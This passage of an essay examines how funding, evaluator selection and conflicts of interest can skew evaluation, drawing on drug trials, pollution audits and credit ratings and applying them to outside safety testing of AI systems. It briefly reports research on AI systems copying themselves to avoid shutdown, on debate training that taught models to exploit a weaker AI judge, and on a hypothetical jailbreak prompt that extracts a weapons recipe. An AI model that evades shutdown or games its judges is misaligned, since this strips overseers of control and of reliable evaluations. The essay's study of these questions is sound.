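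In 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a public body, began a large trial that counted deaths, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registry record. In the final figures for two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients who took them had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). The drugs could suppress irregular heartbeats, which is what the short studies had measured, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing them did not help patients survive and could increase mortality. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that such drugs caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

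Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money, and that several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Conflicts of interest existed, but Holman and Bruner do not think they were the main cause. The companies found researchers who already used convenient methods and made those researchers more productive, a process Holman and Bruner call *industrial selection*.

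Much of what Popper asked for was present. Researchers with different views published and attended the same conferences, and a regulator oversaw the process. The error still lasted for years, until someone used public money to run the expensive test.

### Simulating industrial selection

A single case cannot rule out that the money changed researchers' minds, so Holman and Bruner built a version of Zollman's model in which money cannot change their minds. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The true success rate is 45% with the drug and 50% without it. The researchers' methods differ, so the same drug can look better in one laboratory than in another. Holman and Bruner represent this by drawing each researcher's success rates from bell curves centred on the true rates, with wider curves for more varied methods. Each researcher can run between 50 and 100 trials a round.

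Every round goes as follows:

1. Researchers test whichever option they think is better, as often as their resources allow.
2. They update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.
4. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs and copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying a particular researcher is the number of trials that researcher runs divided by the total for everyone who might be copied.

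Funding therefore puts more flattering results in front of colleagues and makes newcomers more likely to learn a flattering method. Suppose that a quarter of the researchers have such methods and that everyone runs 75 trials. A newcomer then has a 25% chance of learning a flattering method. If the company pays for 20 extra trials by each researcher who has one, the chance rises to 30%, and with 100 extra trials each it rises to 44%. A newcomer who learns a flattering method also qualifies for the company's money.

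Holman and Bruner compared simulated communities that had no industry funding with ones in which industry paid for 20 or 100 extra trials. Even modest funding made a community much less likely to settle on the truth, and more funding made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no effect, because the company could not select researchers by their methods.

Independent grants can make a research community less reliable. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. About half of researchers would qualify without industry money, but 90% of those the company favours would qualify with the 20 extra trials it funds, so the agency would mostly reinforce the company's choices. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials in deciding who qualified, its grants made the community considerably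 more reliable.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. They simulated 100 scientists over 400 rounds, with a company that had to learn from experience whom to fund. They had not expected the company to succeed, but it often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder, but the company still sometimes succeeded.

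They also doubt that a public agency could tell which work had industry backing. For example, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research blog of Meta, which owns Facebook, lists more than a thousand people the company has funded, but a search found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged money from Meta.

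### What the simulations leave out

These simulations cannot show how often such effects occur. Rosenstock and colleagues describe them as "how-potentially" models, which identify effects that might occur in real communities and deserve investigation. An effect is more credible if it persists when the assumptions change, as industrial selection did when the company had to learn whom to fund, and more credible still if there is a plausible historical example.

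For Popper's argument, the main weakness of these models is that the simulated researchers share data but do not criticise each other. None of them can object, for example, that a regular heartbeat is a poor proxy for survival. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) says that models of this type have only a very limited notion of argument. The lack of criticism also explains why a variety of methods does harm in Holman and Bruner's model, although Longino and Solomon expected variety to help. Some of the methods in the model give wrong answers, and the researchers cannot find out which. Real criticism might expose the bad methods, though Lown's warnings did not do so in time.

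*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) comes a little closer to real argument. Its simulated researchers each hold two rival theories of combustion at once, one based on oxygen and the other on a supposed substance called phlogiston. Half of them observe how much gas is consumed in burning, and the other half observe how the weight of the burnt material changes. When the researchers tell each other only what each theory predicts, the two groups settle on different theories. When they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups settle on the oxygen theory, which is correct.

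An embedded evaluator and a university group also see different parts of the same AI system, so publishing their confidence as well as their scores might help them. But this worked in the simulation because everyone reported their confidence sincerely, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract may not.

Other recent simulations change who the researchers are or how they learn. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), researchers can copy the whole strategy of their most successful neighbour, much as an evaluator might adopt a popular benchmark. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) tests whether the most influential scientists are also the most accurate, which Holman and Bruner's model gives little reason to expect. *Science Utopia?* (2026) uses language models as researchers and gives them unequal incentives. Those at universities compete for grants, while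 those in industry receive internal funding tied to accepted papers. The more such simulations include, the harder it is to tell which assumption produced a result.

### Selection among AI evaluators

Suppose 20 groups could test whether Heron helps people make biological weapons. Five of them ask a standard set of dangerous questions and count refusals, which takes a few days. Others give amateurs a harmless practice task and measure whether Heron helps them complete it, which takes months. All 20 sincerely believe in their methods. Larkfield invites the five groups that count refusals, perhaps only because they are quick, and gives them early access and free computing. They publish on launch day, and journalists quote them. Within a few years they have tested more unreleased models than anyone else, and they train the newcomers. Counting refusals becomes the normal way to test a model,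 just as checking whether a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats became the normal way to test it.

Many safeguards for organisational independence would not prevent this. SecureBio's rule about payment, for example, protects its findings from pressure but does not affect whom developers invite. A guaranteed right to publish would not help either, since the five groups would publish what they believed.

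Something similar has happened in social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration on the 2020 American election for which Meta worked with two lead academics who already had ties to the company. The leads could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that researchers with such access publish more in leading journals and may then become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else's work. They do not accuse the academics of misconduct, and the arrangement does not mean that the findings were wrong.

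They also show how much a study's conclusion can depend on its method. One Meta study of the platform's benefits to well-being counted a result as significant if its p-value, the probability of so large an effect arising by chance, was below 10%. The election studies used a stricter standard, which included a correction for testing many hypotheses. In one of them, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stayed off the platform. The p-value was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the study reported no significant effect. Either standard is defensible, but a company that could choose researchers based on which standard they preferred could influence the conclusion without discussing it with them.

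A funder can select research by subject as well as by method. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work drew attention to a cause other than smoking. An AI developer could similarly fund excellent work on how criminals misuse chatbots and leave its own design decisions unstudied.

The comparison with drug companies has limits. Developers have some reason to hire strict evaluators, at least privately, because a fault found before release does less damage than a scandal afterwards. Holman and Bruner's model also has only one interested funder, whereas donors who worry about AI may favour methods that produce alarming results. Selection by the two sides could partly cancel out if they had similar resources, but only developers can grant early access. They can also withhold it, whereas the company in the model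 can make its favourites more productive but cannot stop anyone else from working.

AI evaluators have one advantage over cardiologists. They can test a method on a model with a known weakness in days, instead of waiting years to see whether patients survive. If counting refusals missed weaknesses that other methods found, everyone could see it. Someone would still have to pay for the comparison, though, and a foundation that gave its grants to the groups with the longest record of testing unreleased models would be funding people developers had already chosen.

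## Experiments on discussion, debate and conflicts of interest

Simulated researchers mostly share data and cannot argue, but psychologists have studied people who can. In some experiments, one person with a good argument persuades a whole group. In others, people who learn what the rest of the group thinks become more confident, but the group's answer doesn't improve. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right.

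### When one good argument is enough

Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda. Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is anyone married looking at anyone unmarried? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

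Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave this problem to 98 Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students in the final analysis, 22% solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussion. Eleven groups contained at least one person who had already solved it. All eleven adopted that person's answer, including five in which everybody else had agreed on the wrong one. Confidence doesn't explain this, since in four of the eleven groups the most confident member was wrong. (The researchers left out a twelfth group, which rejected the standard answer on the reasonable ground that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried.)

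In another experiment, Trouche and colleagues separated the argument from the person making it. They recruited 215 people online and showed each of them a short written argument against the answer they had given. Of the 166 who had made the usual mistake, 65 changed their minds, while none of the 19 who had solved the problem did. The researchers then altered the question so that the same argument was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered the new question correctly.

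These puzzles are close to the best case for Popper. Anyone who follows the argument can see that it is correct, and nobody gains by resisting it. Even so, people sometimes accepted a confident wrong answer over the correct one. When the same researchers gave 10-year-olds an arithmetic puzzle about a stamp collector, the right answer prevailed in only 8 of the 13 groups in which a child had found it. They also cite an older experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs gave the wrong answer.

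Two other psychologists, Laughlin and Ellis, wrote that people who are right need "sufficient ability, motivation, and time" to demonstrate it to the rest. AI evaluators often lack one of these, or lack permission to share their evidence. A red team with a prompt that gets a recipe out of Heron can demonstrate that it is right, much as a student who has solved the puzzle can, if it is allowed to show people the prompt. The embedded evaluator who worried about a hurried patch could not show the public anything.

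### Seeing the answers without the reasons

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it. When they could only show each other their answers, it spread little or not at all.

When people make estimates, seeing others' answers can do some harm. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students worked in sessions of 12 and estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average estimate for some questions, every estimate for others, and neither for the rest. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

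When students could see what others had estimated, their answers converged and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, where an outsider would be less likely to look for it.

Discussion can make individual estimates more accurate without improving their average. The average squared error of a set of estimates equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. Suppose that Heron answers 12% of dangerous requests, and four evaluators put the figure at 4%, 6%, 10% and 12%. Their average, 8%, is 4 points too low, which gives a squared error of 16. The variance is 10, so the average individual squared error is 26. The evaluators then read each other's reports and move to 7%, 8%, 8% and 9%. The average is still 8%, but the variance falls to 0.5 and the average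 individual squared error to 16.5. Readers are nevertheless worse off, because the true figure now lies outside the range of estimates and the close agreement makes 8% look more reliable than it is.

In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, the collective error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, because most students had guessed too low and a few enormous guesses pulled the average up. The harm was also smaller for easier questions. The students could not speak to each other, so the experiment shows what happens when people copy numbers, which is very different from criticism.

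Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires eight general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer, and finally people answered all eight alone again. Complete records were available for 280 groups, or 1,400 people.

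The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. On questions the groups had not discussed, averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the result. In a repeat with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the original crowd's. When asked how they had reached agreement, these students gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together.

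Discussion reduced the variety of opinion within each group, as in Zurich, but moved the groups further apart. Averaging across groups could therefore cancel more of their errors. After discussion, five people from five different groups did better than the whole audience had done independently. But the agreed answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' initial answers. This suggests that AI evaluators might do best in several small teams that argue internally and do not see each other's results until all have reported.

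The results in Zurich and Buenos Aires may differ because people can at least partly check an answer when they hear the reasons for it. Someone who sees only eleven other estimates of the murder rate can't tell which is best. If a person explains how they estimated the height of a tower, the others can notice that the person misremembered the number of floors. The two experiments also differed in their questions, group sizes and methods of averaging answers, so they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to questions on which people can easily judge whether the group's answer is right, and to groups whose members aren't voting strategically.

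### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Some disputes about AI concern events that nobody can demonstrate in advance. One approach is adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project run in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting, and two experts on the subject. The eleven concerned participants were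 all experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's modest shift may have had little to do with the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policy makers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap between the two groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

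The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could, for example, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. But going by the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a single question is unlikely to settle a large disagreement, because people who knew of such a question would already disagree less.

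Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. This reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups also said they would change their views if their peers did, which could mean that they trusted their peers' reasoning or that they wanted to fit in.

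The experiment was small, and the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped find the concerned participants. Still, it is sobering that serious people could argue for so long, understand each other and barely change their views. They agreed that an evaluator's finding could change their minds, so it matters that both sides believe the evaluator.

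### How taking a side affects private judgement

Nobody in the experiments with puzzles and estimates stood to gain from a wrong answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion seems to help when a group's members have common incentives but disagree. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found that such incentives can make groups decide worse.

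Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest exaggerate in public but keep an accurate view in private. If so, they could give honest advice when rewarded for honesty. The study put 112 people in groups of four. One person in each group was selling a company, another wanted to buy it, and each had an agent. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of experts.

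The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They knew that their roles had affected their valuations, but each group thought, on average, that the effect was less than $1 million.

Agents on a flat fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from their clients' success. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and agents who earned a share of the deal or hoped for future business. With only 56 agents divided among six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could have missed an effect of money. Still, the result suggests that changing how a developer pays an evaluator would leave some bias in place. The hurried patch in Heron might look less worrying to someone who has spent two months helping Larkfield's engineers, however they were paid.

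In a third experiment, with another 112 people, all the agents earned a flat fee and some never met their clients. The sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others, but the difference could have arisen by chance. When offered a bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% of the agents took it, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

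The two sides' biases nearly cancelled each other out. The midpoint between their private valuations was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third, both very close to the experts' figure. But each side had the same number of agents. Published AI evaluations lack this balance whenever developers commission most of them.

Moore and colleagues' first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five hypothetical cases on which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors told to imagine working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told to imagine working for an outside investor. The gap is modest, but so was the pressure on the auditors, who had no real clients and didn't have to defend their decisions. The auditors also had reason to be careful.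 They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Moore and colleagues conclude that if much of this bias is unintentional, heavier penalties for fraud will do little to reduce it, because people who believe their own judgements don't think they are committing fraud. This seems right for ambiguous cases. But their participants had only a few dollars at stake, so the results cannot show what happens when an auditor's livelihood depends on a client. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, came closer to testing that.

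### Whether disclosure helps

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that requiring people to disclose their conflicts of interest, the usual remedy, can make matters worse. In their experiment, advisers told estimators how much money they thought a jar of coins contained. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high, and only some estimators knew about this conflict of interest. Advisers who gained from high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the estimator knew of their interest. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough.

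Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure could have this effect. An adviser may feel free to exaggerate once the client has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the discount the client will probably apply. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further experiments on both mechanisms. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the advisers reputations to protect and again presented evidence of perverse effects, though they also suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

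Other researchers have found that disclosure helps under some conditions. In experiments by Koch and Schmidt, it reduced bias when clients learned how accurate earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found that it worked when clients could punish bad advisers, even at a cost to themselves, and Sunita Sah found that it worked when advisers followed a norm of putting clients first.

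Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. For example, Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, so advice outside that range was plainly false, and feedback in the next round exposed it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, the system automatically punished a bad adviser once a client asked for sanctions, and Church and Kuang concede that real clients often can't tell bias from bad luck. Cain has a stake in defending the original finding, but the experiments do differ in the way he and Banker describe.

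Both sets of results can apply to AI evaluation. If a critic discloses that she works for a rival and publishes a prompt that defeats Heron's safeguards, readers can try the prompt, and a false claim would damage her reputation. If a commissioned evaluator discloses that Larkfield covered its costs and then judges the safeguards "adequate", readers have no such check. They know which way the evaluator might be biased, but not by how much. Cain and Banker point to research on anchoring, in which a number influenced people's estimates even after a clear warning that it was random. They also fear that disclosure will replace efforts to remove the conflict.

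Readers have similar trouble with results that a party withholds. The economists' disclosure game predicts that sceptical readers will treat silence as bad news, which leads nearly everyone to disclose. In a laboratory version, Jin (2015) found that people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less favourable. Recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Someone who buys an AI system once a year gets very little such feedback.

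### AI systems that debate before a judge

Some AI researchers hope to use debate to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's errors, as opposing sides do in an adversarial court.

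The early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that without hidden information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without one. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same year, Wells and colleagues trained models through debates before a weaker AI judge. The training made the models more accurate in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

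Carro and colleagues' own experiment used 507 people as judges. Each question had one true and one false answer, and concerned scientific or technological developments that few of the judges would know about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". The judges chose an answer, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. A comparison group instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others. The researchers also tested AI judges. The table shows how often each kind of judge was right before and after the debate or questioning. All the AI judges in the table read debates.

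| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Small groups of people who read a debate, voting by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Debate significantly improved people's judgement, but they were still right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The people who read debates also had worse judgement at the start than those who questioned an adviser, so they had more room to improve. Those who said they were at least 85% confident after a debate were more reliable, with 75% of them right, but they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

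Some judges then discussed the debate in small groups, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63% just before the discussion and 62% after it. The result may differ from the one in Buenos Aires because the debaters had already made the arguments that a discussion would have brought out.

The AI judges were much less dependable. In the table, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant, and most of the other models changed little. Their discussions often spread errors. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, telling some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. Judges who were right but outnumbered switched to the majority view 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges who were wrong but outnumbered. When the panels mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so correct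 minorities switched less often than mistaken ones. Discussion also raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. Models whose errors are correlated seem to need different models on the panel before they can correct each other.

Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of the same model and had equal space to argue, so neither had an advantage in skill or resources. The lone adviser is the opposite extreme, where nobody argues the other side, and people who heard only that adviser became no more accurate. Public disputes about AI usually fall between these extremes. In a debate about Heron, Larkfield could present hundreds of test results, while the critic would have one transcript and a closed account.

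## Evidence from pollution audits, credit ratings, vehicle tests and drug trials

Auditors with real clients can lose much of their income over an unfavourable report, unlike the participants in the experiments on conflicts of interest. Researchers have studied several markets with such auditors, and in some they could check the reports against the facts.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send a yearly audit to its Pollution Control Board. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the scheme required auditors to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the Board ban anyone who filed an inaccurate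 report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the safeguards had achieved little. Auditors and factories told them that $200 to $300 would buy a report. Plants paid about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

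Working with the Board, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 with all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for a reformed system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, which was enough to cover the measurements.
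3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made back-checks, unannounced repeat measurements, of a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked some of these plants too, without warning their auditors.

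Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of plants in that system as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

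The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre. Plants discharged 191 milligrams per litre on average, and the legal limit was 30. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest audit. The Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

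The size of the reduction is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have arisen by chance.

### The same auditors under two systems

The reform seems to have changed how audit firms reported, rather than only attracting more honest auditors. Some firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant outside it. Back-checks of these firms' readings also suggested that they reported more accurately under the reform, but that result was less certain.

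The auditors' character can't explain the difference, because the same firm that would falsify a reading for a client who could fire it reported more truthfully when the client couldn't. Vetting auditors for integrity, or publishing a list of trustworthy ones, might therefore have left most of the problem unsolved.

The result can be reconciled with the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which agents on a flat fee were still biased towards their clients. Those agents were estimating what a company was worth, which leaves much more room for sincere bias than a pollution reading does. Auditors who reported readings they had never taken must have known they were doing so, and people can stop doing something deliberate when they no longer gain from it.

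The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most. The sample was too small to test them separately, so the researchers introduced the first three as a package. They also doubted that the parts would work alone:

- An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could pocket the extra money, or pass some of it to the client.
- Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.
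- Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements.

Two comparisons give weak evidence about individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. After a recent back-check, auditors also seemed to report more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be back-checked too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the same time might explain the results.

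More frequent government inspections didn't have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same researchers, describes a parallel trial in which retired Board staff raised the number of official inspections from roughly two a year to four. The inspected plants received more citations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a sanction.

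The Gujarat pollution audits did not require public criticism. The reports went to the plant and the regulator, and auditors never had to answer an opponent. Popper's idea that others should be able to repeat a result was still central, but it worked because the regulator could send someone into a factory unannounced to repeat the measurement.

### Gujarat after the experiment

According to 3ie (2019), a non-profit that helped fund the research, the Board approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. It adopted random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic experts, but not the bonus for accuracy. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns the auditors, so that neither they nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant.

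India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later took a much less favourable view of the scheme. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution, reviewed the audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six audits calculated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those did so incorrectly. The plant auditors' air readings didn't match the data from the Board's inspections and automatic monitors, and the public could not see the audit reports. The national auditor concluded that these failings defeated the scheme's purpose.

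This doesn't show that the auditors had returned to falsifying readings. The review had no comparison group, and it covered large plants such as refineries and power stations, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized ones. Readings taken on different days can also differ without anyone falsifying them. But mismatches deter falsification only if someone follows them up, and the Board had less and less capacity to do this. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of samples it analysed per permit it had granted under the main pollution laws fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's posts.

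Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects might be weaker in the long run, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The later record suggests another risk, that a regulator will keep the software but neglect the checking.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) extended random assignment of auditors to a national system of environmental audits. The rules are not entirely clear about who chooses the auditor, because one requires random assignment while another refers to audits that a company assigns. They leave fees to later guidelines, and the provision on monitoring auditors' performance does not mention back-checks. Auditors must also keep all information about a project confidential. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine auditors'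 credibility and public participation.

### Competition among rating agencies

Gujarat's factories could shop for a lenient auditor because many audit firms competed for their business. According to the theory of ratings shopping, more competition of this kind can make reports worse, and economists have looked for this effect in credit ratings.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated corporate bond ratings, until Fitch became a serious competitor. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2010) measured competition by Fitch's market share and found that ratings were higher where Fitch had grown. The ratings there were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Companies becoming safer could have raised ratings, but there is no obvious reason it would have made them less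 informative.

Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that inaccurate ratings are a failure of competition only if the purpose of competition is to produce accurate ones. Bond issuers pay the agencies and want high ratings, and competition seems to serve them well.

This finding is disputed. The industries where Fitch gained business were not randomly chosen, so something else about them might have raised their ratings. Other economists who tried to account for such unobserved differences found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. There is also evidence that standards for corporate ratings became stricter over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition simply lowered standards.

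Studies that compare different evaluators of the same investments avoid some of these problems. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency and found that the team which monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team which issued them.

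Regulation may also weaken the effect of competition. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings, suggests that the agency DBRS rated relatively leniently to establish itself. But it also finds that regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share. The evidence from ratings therefore supports the theory, but does not show how large the effect is or whether competition itself causes it.

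### Vehicle tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private testing stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could compete by passing cars but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and a regular customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

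Each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's mileage, age, make and model. Only about 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led to passes for roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

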